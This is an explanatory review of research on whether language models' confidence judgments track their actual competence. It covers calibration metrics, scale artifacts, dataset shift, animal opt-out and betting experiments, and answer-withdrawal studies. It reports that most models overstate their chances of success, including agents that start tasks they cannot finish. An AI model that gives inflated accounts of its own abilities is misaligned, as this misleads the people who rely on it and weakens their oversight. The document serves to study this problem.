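# Testing whether an AI system's self-assessments follow its competence when tasks or conditions change

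## How self-assessment and competence are measured

A language model's self-assessment is a statement or choice about how likely it is to succeed on a task or a kind of task. For example, a model might say whether it can fix a particular bug, how sure it is of a date, or what it is good at. Its competence is how often it succeeds. How well the two match matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on the model's answer. It matters more when the model works as an agent, taking many actions in a row with little supervision, because an agent that overrates its chances will start jobs it cannot finish.

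Developers build these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text to predict each token (a word or word fragment) from the ones before it. In tuning, developers train it further on sample replies and on feedback so that it responds to questions instead of continuing the text. The feedback is often people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both stages can shape what a model says about itself. The pretraining text includes many discussions of which questions are hard and what AI models tend to get wrong, and a model can repeat these without using any information about its own state. Tuning can then reward a confident or modest manner whether or not it is warranted. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large pretrained models gave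 accurate probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, while RLHF-tuned versions looked miscalibrated. Adjusting the temperature, a single number that flattens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities together, corrected most of the miscalibration. At least in that case, tuning seems to have changed how extreme the model's probabilities were more than it changed their relative order.

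### The forms a self-assessment takes

The most direct method is to prompt the model for an answer together with its confidence, as a percentage or a probability between 0 and 1. Some researchers prefer words to numbers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model receives a question and its earlier answer, then picks one of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each corresponding to a tenth of the probability range.

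A yes-or-no answer is crude, but the probability of "yes" gives a finer measure of confidence, and it is available because a language model assigns a probability to every token it might produce next. Kadavath and colleagues had a model propose an answer, asked it whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability of the token for "true", which they called P(True). They also defined P(IK), for "I know", as the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly, and trained a small extra output on the network to predict it from the question alone. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measures the same models' confidence using P(True), a percentage and a worded scale, before and after tuning, with and without the chat format.

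Researchers can also use the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, instead of asking how confident it is. A high probability means the model was likely to produce that wording, which is related to the answer being correct but is not the same thing.

A model's choices can reveal its self-assessment without it stating a probability. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) gave 490 mathematics questions to models from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1. Before answering, each model chose whether to solve the question or delegate it to a stronger system. Every model chose to solve more often than it answered correctly in a separate test. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) let models accept or decline contracts that paid one dollar for success and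 cost one dollar for failure. These decisions reflect attitude to risk as well as confidence. With those payoffs, a system that cares only about expected profit should accept whenever it puts its chance of success above one half, while a cautious one will decline some contracts even though it expects to succeed.

The broadest form of self-assessment is a general self-description, in which the model rates its skill at a kind of task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested this on tasks where a model must estimate the probability of an outcome without training examples. The ratings were comparatively unreliable predictors of how well the model then performed.

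The timing of a self-assessment question matters as much as its form. P(IK) is an advance assessment, made before any attempt at the task, while P(True) is made after the fact, once there is an answer to judge. The two draw on different information. Judging a finished answer largely means judging a claim about the world, and Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK) because they wanted a question about the model.

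Most of the older work measures self-assessment after a model has answered. Barkan and colleagues instead asked models beforehand for their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately had them do the tasks. All the models overestimated how often they would succeed. Newer models can work through a problem in hidden reasoning before they reply, so the researchers switched that reasoning off to keep the models from solving the task while assessing it. *Blind Spots* (2026) also reports overconfidence on work in a computer terminal. On one benchmark, the predicted success rate exceeded the true one by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Barkan and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before.

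### Competence depends on the protocol

Measuring competence, like measuring self-assessment, depends on choices the researcher makes. Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. For their training experiments, Yang and colleagues sampled five answers to each question. They counted an open-ended mathematics question as within the model's ability if at least one of the five answers was correct. For multiple-choice science questions, which are easier to guess, they required at least three correct answers.

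These rules can produce very different results. If a model answers a question correctly on 30% of its attempts, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, while its chance of three or more is about 16%. The same decision to delegate this question is therefore probably a mistake under the one-in-five rule and probably a good choice under the majority rule. In a fair test, the model has to assess the same thing that is measured, including the number of attempts, the tools and the time. In a later experiment on longer software tasks, Barkan and colleagues did this by asking the model for its chance of success within the 70 tool calls it had available.

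Errors in marking answers can look like findings about confidence. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) withdrew a result for this reason. Its first two versions reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence, without exception. They used an automatic marker that compared each answer with a list of accepted ones and tended to reject correct answers inside longer sentences. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Better marking raised the measured accuracy of the four models by between 2.7 and 13.3 percentage points, and the reported pattern weakened on one set of questions and vanished on the other. The same marking fault would make a wordy but well-calibrated model look overconfident by up to 13 points.

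### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

For each of *N* questions, the researcher now has a confidence *pᵢ* and a result *yᵢ*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The simplest summary is average confidence minus average success, which is how the 13 and 38 points above were calculated. This summary can hide large errors in confidence, since overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others.

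Expected calibration error (ECE) guards against some of this cancelling. The researcher sorts the answers into *B* bins by confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*, acc(*b*) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(*b*) is their average confidence. The score, for which zero is perfect, measures calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the rate of success at that confidence.

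The Brier score works on single answers and needs no bins:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Zero is again perfect, and a model that always says 50% gets 0.25.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

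$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(p_{\text{right}}>p_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{right}}=p_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model that halved all of them would get the same score.

Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and gives 60% confidence for every answer. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its confidence scores match its overall accuracy but don't help identify which answers are right.

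Model B also gets 60 right, but it assigns 80% confidence to those and 50% to the 40 it gets wrong. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32, which is poor, but its Brier score is 0.124 and its AUROC is 1. Model B is more useful for deciding which answers to trust, even though model A has the lower calibration error. A low calibration error alone is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge, since a model can achieve it by learning only its average accuracy.

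A model's choice between solving a task and delegating it doesn't include a probability, so Yang and colleagues use a different score, macro F1. For each option, they combine the share of the model's choices of that option that were right with the share of cases calling for that option in which the model chose it. They then average the results for the two options, with 1 as a perfect score.

### Meta-d′ and open-ended questions

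AUROC has a weakness of its own, which is that it partly reflects how good the model is at the task. Psychologists met the same problem in people and answered it with signal detection theory. In a typical experiment a person decides whether a faint signal was present or absent, then rates how sure they are. The quantity d′ measures how well the decisions separate the two cases:

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

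The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the person's confidence ratings. If the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 1, the ratings use all the information behind the decisions, and if it is below 1, they use only some of it. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) present the ratio as a way to separate a model's self-monitoring from its ability.

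Most questions people ask a language model don't offer two alternatives. When asked who wrote a certain novel, the model gives a name rather than choosing between "present" and "absent", so there is no two-way decision from which to calculate d′. One can still calculate d′ by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives, as an earlier version of Cacioli's signal-detection paper did. But d′ and meta-d′ are then calculated from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction. The remaining differences in the ratio reflect how widely confidence varies among right answers compared with wrong ones. In the paper's own data, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.95 with a measure of that relative spread.

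The version of July 2026 drops the ratio and uses a measure from information theory:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

*H* is the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct before one sees the confidence, and *I* is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. Model A would score 0 and model B would score 1. Small samples inflate the score, so Cacioli subtracts the score that remains after randomly shuffling the confidences. With token probabilities as the confidence, the four models scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia questions, and scores also differed between subjects. The new measure ranked the models in the same order as AUROC, so the simpler AUROC would have been enough for this sample. The survey by Liu and colleagues still repeats the claim that AUROC and the ratio rank models in opposite orders, but that claim depended on the ratio,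 which Cacioli's paper no longer uses.

### The scale changes the result

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested how six large models report their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, using questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. For every model, the three most frequent numbers made up more than 78% of all reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. When Dai and Wang moved the bottom of the scale to 60 and explained that 60 now meant no confidence, the models' reports bunched near the top. On a scale from 3 to 38, as many as 21% of one model's replies fell clearly outside the permitted range, and more than half of every model's reports were still multiples of five. The reports seem to reflect a habit of writing round numbers, picked up from text, at least as much as they measure anything inside the model.

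Small models can be worse. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, put trivia questions to seven of them and found that on average 91.7% of the stated percentages were 95 or higher. A worded scale with ten classes did not help. With it, five of the seven models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, though they had answered most correctly when asked for a percentage. The wording was the same as in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, but that study showed the model its earlier answer next to the scale. Cacioli put the request to rate "the answer above" in the opening instructions, with no answer above it. This difference probably explains much of the drop in accuracy, though the paper does not establish the cause.

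Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. Their main evidence is that meta-d′/d′ rises for every model, such as from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2. But they calculate both terms of the ratio from confidence and correctness, so the objection above applies. They also report lower expected calibration error (ECE). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-5.2's ECE drops from 0.082 to 0.054 when the bins are equally wide. It drops only from 0.051 to 0.048 when the bins hold equal numbers of answers, so most of the gain comes from where the bin edges fall. *I-CALM* (2026) also tried several scales on GPT-4o mini, including 0–20, and found its confidence measures consistent across all of them.

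That null result concerns averages over many questions, and individual confidence reports may still change. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the wording of prompts and scored how steady the reported confidence stayed, with higher scores meaning steadier reports. Rewording the request for an answer gave a score of 0.986. Changing the request for confidence, by using a different scale or replacing "probability" with a word such as "certainty", gave 0.913.

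Token probabilities avoid the round numbers, but they depend on the text that precedes the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers, stated confidences and marking fixed for five models on four sets of questions, and measured the token probabilities in different contexts. These probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence stayed at 0.702, which was better than token probability after the bare question but worse after the original prompt. A researcher who changes the questions and the prompt together therefore cannot tell which change moved the score.

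## What it means for a self-assessment to track competence

A model that has learned its average accuracy in each subject can do well on both calibration and discrimination without having any information about its present abilities. Suppose a model answers 90% of history questions and 30% of law questions correctly, and has learned in training to state 90% confidence on every history question and 30% on every law question. On a test with 100 questions of each kind, its expected calibration error is 0. Its AUROC is about 0.81, because most of its right answers are in history and most of its wrong ones are in law. Anyone who saw only these scores would think the model knew its own limits fairly well.

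Now suppose its developers train it further on other material, and it forgets so much history that it gets only half of those questions right. Its rule still gives 90% confidence for them. On the same questions as before, its calibration error rises to 0.20 and its AUROC falls to 0.60. The good scores on the first test were real, but they depended on the rule happening to match the model's abilities at the time.

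A self-assessment tracks competence if it changes when competence changes and stays the same when only appearances change. A tester therefore cannot establish tracking from one fixed set of questions, however good the score. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right in a room at 20 degrees, and repeated readings in that room won't reveal the fault. Likewise, if a system always reports 90% confidence and answers 90% of a set of history questions correctly, asking it ten thousand more questions like these would measure its accuracy more precisely but wouldn't show whether its confidence changes when its accuracy does.

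In this example the topic is a question-side cue, a feature of the question that predicts success without any information about the particular system. Such cues are often accurate, and a model that ignored them would give worse estimates, but they cannot show whether the model has changed.

### Four cases

A tester can vary the model's competence, the question-side cues, both, or neither.

| | Question-side cues stay the same | Question-side cues change |
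|---|---|---|
| **Competence stays the same** | Put the same questions to the same model again. Confidence should stay put. | Reword the questions without making them harder. Confidence should stay put. |
| **Competence changes** | Weaken or strengthen the model and repeat the questions. Confidence should move. | Switch to a harder or easier subject. Confidence should move. |

Repeating the test with nothing changed gives the tester a baseline, because a model's stated confidence varies from run to run, as its answers do. If average confidence moves by three points on a plain repeat, a three-point drop after an intervention is weak evidence that the intervention had any effect.

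Rewording questions can expose the history-and-law rule. Suppose the tester rewrites some law questions as anecdotes about the past, and the model still gets 30% of them right. If its confidence jumps to 90%, it was responding to how the questions looked. The tester has to measure accuracy again after rewording, which can accidentally make a question harder or easier. Steady confidence alone is weak evidence that a self-assessment tracks competence, because a model whose confidence is always 90% would also pass.

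Changing the model while keeping the questions is the most direct test of whether confidence depends on the model's own state. If confidence in history falls from 90% to about 50% while confidence in law stays at 30%, no rule based on the questions alone can explain the drop. The law questions are an important control because the change might have made the model sound less sure of everything. The tester also has to avoid mentioning in the prompt that the model is a reduced version, because the model can then lower its confidence based on expectations about small models learned in training. If the model solves the questions while assessing them, its confidence may track its competence only because it reflects how the attempt went.

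Switching to a harder subject is much easier to arrange, since it requires only a second set of questions. But it is the hardest case to interpret when the model's confidence adjusts correctly. If accuracy and confidence both fall from 80% to 50%, the model may have used information about itself, or it may have recognised the kind of question most models get wrong. A bad result is clearer, because confidence that stays at 80% while accuracy falls to 50% is not tracking competence on those questions, whatever the reason.

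### How far confidence moves

Tracking comes in degrees, and a simple ratio makes this concrete:

$$R=\frac{\text{change in mean confidence}}{\text{change in accuracy}}$$

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.50 and its mean confidence falls from 0.85 to 0.79. The ratio is −0.06 / −0.30, or 0.2, so confidence moved by a fifth of the amount it should have. A ratio of 1 means confidence moved by as much as accuracy, 0 means it did not move, and a negative ratio means it moved in the opposite direction from accuracy. The model with the history-and-law rule has a ratio of 0 on the history questions.

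This ratio is an illustration, not a standard metric, and would be a poor measure if used alone. It is unstable when accuracy hardly changes. With 200 fresh questions each time, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about four percentage points in this range, so a measured fall from 0.80 to 0.77 would make the ratio almost meaningless. The ratio also doesn't measure the initial gap between confidence and accuracy. A model whose confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.65 while its accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.50 gets a perfect ratio, even though it is overconfident by 15 percentage points both before and after the change.

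A more serious limitation is that mean confidence can change by the right amount while the model misjudges individual questions. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 80 right. After some change, it gets only 50 right. Its confidence drops to 20% on the 50 questions it still answers correctly and stays at 80% on the 50 it now gets wrong. Mean confidence and accuracy have both fallen from 80% to 50%, so the ratio of the two changes is 1. But the AUROC is 0, because every right answer has lower confidence than every wrong one. The case is contrived, but it shows why a tester needs both the change in the mean and the scores on individual answers.

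### Classifiers under dataset shift

Machine-learning researchers were testing confidence under changed conditions before language models could usefully report it in words. An image classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, and the highest probability serves as its confidence. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers and then tested them on data that differed from the training data, a condition called dataset shift. They distorted images at five levels of severity, for example by blurring them or adding noise. They also rotated handwritten digits and ran tests on text and advertising clicks.

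As the shift grew, accuracy fell and the confidence scores got worse, whichever method produced them. Good calibration on the original data did not reliably predict good calibration on the shifted data. Temperature scaling, the single-number correction that Kadavath and colleagues later applied to language models, worked well on data like those used to fit it but much less well under heavy shift. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks generally worked best under shift.

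These results are strong evidence that calibration on one set of data doesn't establish calibration on another. They are weaker evidence about self-knowledge, which Ovadia and colleagues were not trying to measure. Blur makes an image harder to classify, but it is also visible in the image, so even a classifier whose confidence fell by the right amount could have learned only that blurred images are often misclassified.

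### Animals that can decline a test

Psychologists who study animals had to deal with this ambiguity more directly because their subjects could not explain their choices. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) illustrates the problem with an experiment that J. David Smith and colleagues published in 1995. A dolphin learned to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it swap the current trial for an easy one. The dolphin used it mostly for tones close to 2,100 hertz, where it made the most mistakes.

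The dolphin may have known when it was unsure, but difficulty and pitch went together in this experiment, so it could instead have learned that tones in a certain range brought fewer rewards. That would be the animal version of "history 90%, law 30%". Hampton suggests moving the whole task to a new range, where the animal would have to distinguish 3,100 hertz from tones between 2,200 and 3,099 hertz. An animal that responds to its own uncertainty should decline the difficult tones straight away, while one that had learned about particular pitches would have to learn which new ones to decline.

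Hampton distinguishes more broadly between public and private information. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, the friend can judge your chances about as well as you can. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of a certain book, you will probably try to recall it, and the colleague cannot observe that attempt. Only the second judgement uses privileged access, meaning information that the subject has and an outside observer lacks.

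Hampton's 2001 experiment, *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember*, used an opt-out design. A monkey saw an image on a touchscreen and then waited. On two-thirds of the trials it could then choose to take a memory test or decline it, and on the rest it had to take the test. The test was to pick the original image out of four, and a correct choice earned a favourite food. Declining always earned a less attractive food. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on compulsory ones, as expected if they declined when their memory was poor.

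The monkeys had to decide whether to take the test before they saw the four images, so they could not use the look of the test, or their own hesitation over it, as a cue. Hampton then added occasional trials with no image to remember. The monkeys declined these far more often than normal trials, and they also declined more often after longer delays.

Templer (2009), in *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, ran a version of the design with real food, and the results show how easily a question-side cue can confound it. Six monkeys watched an experimenter hide two raisins under one of four cups. After a delay, they could pick a cup or take one guaranteed raisin from a separate well. They were right on 80% of the tests they chose and 61% of the compulsory ones. But they found the two front cups easier than the two back cups, and they declined more often when the raisins were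 at the back. When Templer analysed front and back cups separately, the advantage of chosen tests was no longer significant. A monkey that declined whenever the raisins went under a back cup could have produced much the same overall gap in accuracy.

Three further experiments dealt with this problem. When the experimenter hid no raisins, the monkeys declined 96% of the tests, compared with 31% of normal tests, and the difference was clear from the first session. When the delay varied, accuracy on compulsory tests fell from 92% after three seconds to 29% after 96 seconds, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The share of tests the monkeys declined rose from under 1% to 91%.

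The monkeys may still have been declining anything unusual, so Templer made some trials unusual in a helpful way, by lifting the cup a second time to show the raisins again. The monkeys declined 33% of these tests and 56% of normal ones, the opposite of what a dislike of novelty would produce. The improvement in their memory was less certain. It was barely significant on compulsory tests (one-tailed p = 0.04), and only four of the six monkeys clearly benefited. I still consider this the most useful of the three manipulations, because it raised competence, while the others lowered it.

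### Betting, and transfer to new tasks

Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, had rhesus monkeys bet on whether their answers were right. The monkeys first learned to bet on perceptual tasks, such as picking the longest of several lines. They then moved to a memory task, in which they saw six pictures one after another and had to pick the one they had seen from a set of nine. After each answer, before learning whether it was right, they chose one of two symbols to make a high or low bet. A high bet won three tokens for a correct answer and lost three for a wrong one, while a low bet always won one. The monkeys could exchange tokens for food.

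With these payoffs, a high bet earns more on average only if the chance of being right is above two-thirds. The monkeys bet high more often after correct answers than after errors, and this pattern carried over from the perceptual tasks to the memory task. The memory task had no lines, so the monkeys could not have relied on remembering which lines had been difficult.

Hampton accepts that this transfer rules out cues tied to particular stimuli, but points to response time as a cue that works in both the line and picture tasks. The monkeys took longer over answers that turned out to be wrong, and they bet low after slow answers.

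Later tests of transfer gave weaker results. Brown (2015), in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, trained twelve monkeys to find a circle of a certain size among three others, with an option to decline. Eight learned to decline the hardest trials clearly more often than the easiest. But at a given level of difficulty, they were no more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on compulsory ones. Their choices seem to have followed only the difficulty visible on the screen.

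Brown then gave these eight monkeys a new task based on brightness. In the first session they declined 69% of the tests, up from about 40% on the size task, and two of them declined every test they could. The link between difficulty and declining was not significant for the whole group (p = 0.08), but it was among the other six. After more practice, seven monkeys moved on to judging the length of arcs, and they declined the hardest trials significantly more often than the easiest. The option to decline also proved useful in a later memory test, where they had to choose before seeing the test. Brown calls the evidence for a general, private signal of uncertainty provisional, which seems right, because the improvement across tasks could mean that the monkeys were learning to apply such a signal or that they were getting better at picking up new visual cues.

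A memory task can remove some of those cues. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed six monkeys five images in sequence, then asked which of two had come first. The task is easier when more images came between the two, but the test screen doesn't show how many did. The monkeys declined to take the test more often when the two images had been close together in the sequence. Their response times did not vary reliably with the separation, so slowness is unlikely to explain this, although six animals are too few to rule out a small effect.

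### Does transfer show self-monitoring?

The argument from these experiments has three premises:

1. On the original task, the animal declines or bets low when it is likely to be wrong.
2. The new task shares no observable cue with the original that also predicts success.
3. The animal uses the response correctly on the new task before rewards there could have taught it to.

If all three hold, the remaining explanation is that the animal responds to something about its own state, such as the strength of a memory.

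The premise about early success is the easiest to check, by analysing the first session separately, as Templer and Brown both did. But a session can include over a hundred rewarded trials, so some learning could still happen within it.

The premise about shared cues is the main difficulty, because an experimenter can exclude only the cues they have thought of. Hampton says that the list of alternatives in the paper is probably incomplete. Response speed is one cue that transfers easily, and some evidence suggests that monkeys can fall back on it. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, Cai, Jin and colleagues (2022) measured confidence by how long a monkey kept its hand on its chosen picture while waiting for a possible reward. Normally this waiting time did not correlate with how quickly the monkey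 had answered. A magnetic pulse to part of the prefrontal cortex just after the pictures appeared made waiting times less informative about accuracy without lowering accuracy itself. Waiting times then correlated weakly with response speed (r = −0.20). Only two monkeys took part, but the result suggests that the same behaviour can depend on different information at different times.

People may also bet more when an answer comes easily, without making any judgement about themselves. Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, argue that answering easily feels good, which makes a large bet more attractive. They compared 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic children and adolescents. The autistic group was less accurate than the non-autistic group when stating confidence, but not when betting. In a second experiment, adults stated their confidence and placed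 bets while also doing a task that involved thinking about other people's minds. The extra task made their stated confidence less accurate but didn't affect their bets. Nicholson and colleagues conclude that betting doesn't require people to represent their own mental states. This conclusion assumes that thinking about one's own mind and thinking about other people's minds draw on the same resources, which some psychologists dispute.

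Whether the animal represents its own mind matters little for the narrower question of whether its bets track its competence. Bets that depend on ease of answering will follow competence as long as ease does. They will go wrong when ease no longer matches competence, for example when a question feels easy because the wrong answer is familiar. A tester who wants to know how far to trust a self-assessment therefore needs to find conditions where the two don't match.

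People rely on outside cues too, so Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, consider it questionable to rule out metacognition just because an animal might have used such a cue. They find no test design that excludes every other explanation, and they recommend testing the same species with several designs that each exclude different explanations.

### When transfer fails

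A failed transfer is also ambiguous. Brown's monkeys may have known which brightness trials they would get wrong, but declined too many because the option to decline had never appeared in that setting. Animals often fail to carry over a skill they clearly have to a new setting. *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains* cites a capuchin monkey that was the only one in its group to learn to get food past a trap, but could not solve the same problem when the trap was turned round.

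Monitoring may also work better in some domains than in others. Cai and colleagues gave four monkeys a perceptual task, judging which of two pictures had the higher or lower resolution, and a memory task, judging which of two frames came earlier in a video. Each monkey spent 20 days on each task. Both tasks offer two alternatives, so the ratio meta-d′/d′ suits them better than it suits open-ended questions. The ratio was above zero for every monkey on both tasks, so each could monitor its performance to some extent in both domains. Daily accuracy on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.27, while the correlation for the ratio was 0.11, which was not significant.

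These two correlations only weakly support Cai and colleagues' description of monitoring in macaques as highly domain-specific. With 80 pairs of days, the gap between 0.27 and 0.11 is only about one standard error. Daily estimates of the ratio are also noisy, which pulls any correlation towards zero. In a separate analysis, the ratio differed between the two tasks by more than chance would predict, but when the researchers accounted for the direction of the difference, this held for only two of the four monkeys individually. "Partly domain-specific" is a safer description. The human evidence that Cai and colleagues review is also mixed. In some studies, people who monitor themselves well on one task tend to do so on another, while brain imaging and studies of patients suggest some separation between perception and memory.

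If a language model's self-assessments fail to track its competence on a new subject, that should count against tracking on that subject, not against its self-knowledge in general. It helps to check that the model can use the confidence scale properly in the new setting, for instance by including a few questions it almost always gets right and a few it almost always gets wrong.

A successful transfer is harder to interpret in a language model than in a monkey. An experimenter can know nearly everything a laboratory monkey has seen of a task. A language model's training text covers almost every subject a tester might choose, including which parts of it people find difficult, so a subject that is new to its confidence training is seldom new to the model. Testing on a different subject can show that confidence is not tied to the training questions, but showing that it depends on the model itself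 requires other evidence.

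## Changing the subject, language or wording of the questions

A model that has not been specially trained to state its confidence will still give a number when asked. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) tested ten open models on five sets of questions and found that, before this training, these numbers were essentially unrelated to accuracy. Many larger models do better, but how much better depends on the subject and how the tester asks.

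### Differences between subjects

Cacioli's signal-detection study measured four small models' confidence by the probability they assigned to their own answers. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperature settings, for a total of 224,000 answers. The comparison of subjects uses trivia questions at a single temperature. The scores below give the share of uncertainty about whether an answer is correct that is removed by knowing the model's confidence. The study used this measure in place of meta-d′.

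| Model | Science and technology | Strongest subject |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.140 | 0.350 (sports) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.148 | 0.303 (pop culture) |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.256 | 0.331 (pop culture) |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.079 | 0.275 (pop culture) |

Science and technology came last for all four models, although geography was almost as low for Gemma-2, at 0.084. Some of the gap may come from marking errors. Cacioli estimates that 18% of the answers the automatic marker still rejects are correct. If the marker makes this mistake more often on science questions, confidence will look less informative there than it is.

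Science also ranked near the bottom in a larger comparison. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) gave 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and asked for an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The models included versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. Cacioli sorted the questions into six groups of 250 and calculated AUROC within each. The average was 0.750 for applied professional subjects such as law and medicine, 0.703 for factual recall, 0.697 for social and moral subjects, 0.688 for the humanities, 0.662 for natural science and 0.655 for formal reasoning.

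The applied group came first in all 500 resamplings of the questions, and its lead over every group except factual recall was larger than chance would explain. The other five groups are too close together to rank. Difficulty doesn't explain the order in any simple way, since the models were least accurate on the applied questions (83%) and most accurate on the humanities (92%).

These averages are a poor guide to any one model. A typical model made only 20 errors in each group, and when Cacioli split the questions in half at random, a model's pattern across subjects in one half barely predicted its pattern in the other (r = 0.16). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on natural science, but this was the widest gap among 33 models, so chance probably contributed to it. Repeating a test can also change the score. When GLM-5 answered the same 598 questions again three months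 later, its overall AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.759, although 98.5% of its answers were marked the same both times. That rise is about two-thirds of the average gap between the best and worst subjects.

A model that set its confidence by subject alone, as in the history-and-law rule, would have an AUROC of 0.5 within each subject. Most models in the atlas scored higher, so their confidence depended on more than the subject. But each subject is broad, and a model could still be using narrower cues, such as whether a question mentions an obscure person.

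AUROC also doesn't show whether average confidence falls when a model moves to a subject it is worse at. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence rose with its accuracy on one set of 24 questions (rank correlation 0.55). On 12 other factual questions, it gave 100% confidence eleven times and 95% once, but got eight right. With so few questions, this is more an illustration than a measurement. The change of scale could also explain some of the difference, since the first set used a scale from 1 to 10 and the second used 0 to 100.

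### Do models withdraw their wrong answers?

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested self-assessment with a choice instead of a number. Twenty models answered 524 questions in six sets, on tasks such as learning made-up words, working out what other people believe and comparing quantities. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep it or withdraw it. The main score is the difference between two rates:

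$$\Delta = P(\text{withdraw}\mid\text{wrong}) - P(\text{withdraw}\mid\text{right})$$

A model that withdraws all of its answers or none of them scores 0. A positive score means the model withdraws wrong answers more often than right ones.

The scores differ widely between sets, but some of these differences depend on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 8 percentage points on learning words and 93 on the set that includes comparing quantities. It answered about 98% of the 88 questions in the second set correctly, so the 93 points depend on two errors, both of which it withdrew. GLM-5 scored 0 points on one set and 59 on another, making four and five errors respectively.

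Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, later reanalysed the same data and dropped one set altogether, because its automatic marker was unreliable. Of the 168 errors it had recorded there, at least 73 were correct answers. Pooling the other 452 questions, all with two options, gives steadier figures:

| Model | Errors | Wrong answers withdrawn | Right answers withdrawn | Difference (points) |
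|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 | 60% | 19% | 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 39% | 13% | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 28% | 3% | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 100% | 95% | too few errors |

Fifteen of the 20 models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. So most of the models had some usable information about their errors, but they still kept many wrong answers. Even Haiku 4.5, which had the largest difference between the two withdrawal rates, kept 40% of its wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew nearly every answer, so its choices were useless for separating right answers from wrong ones.

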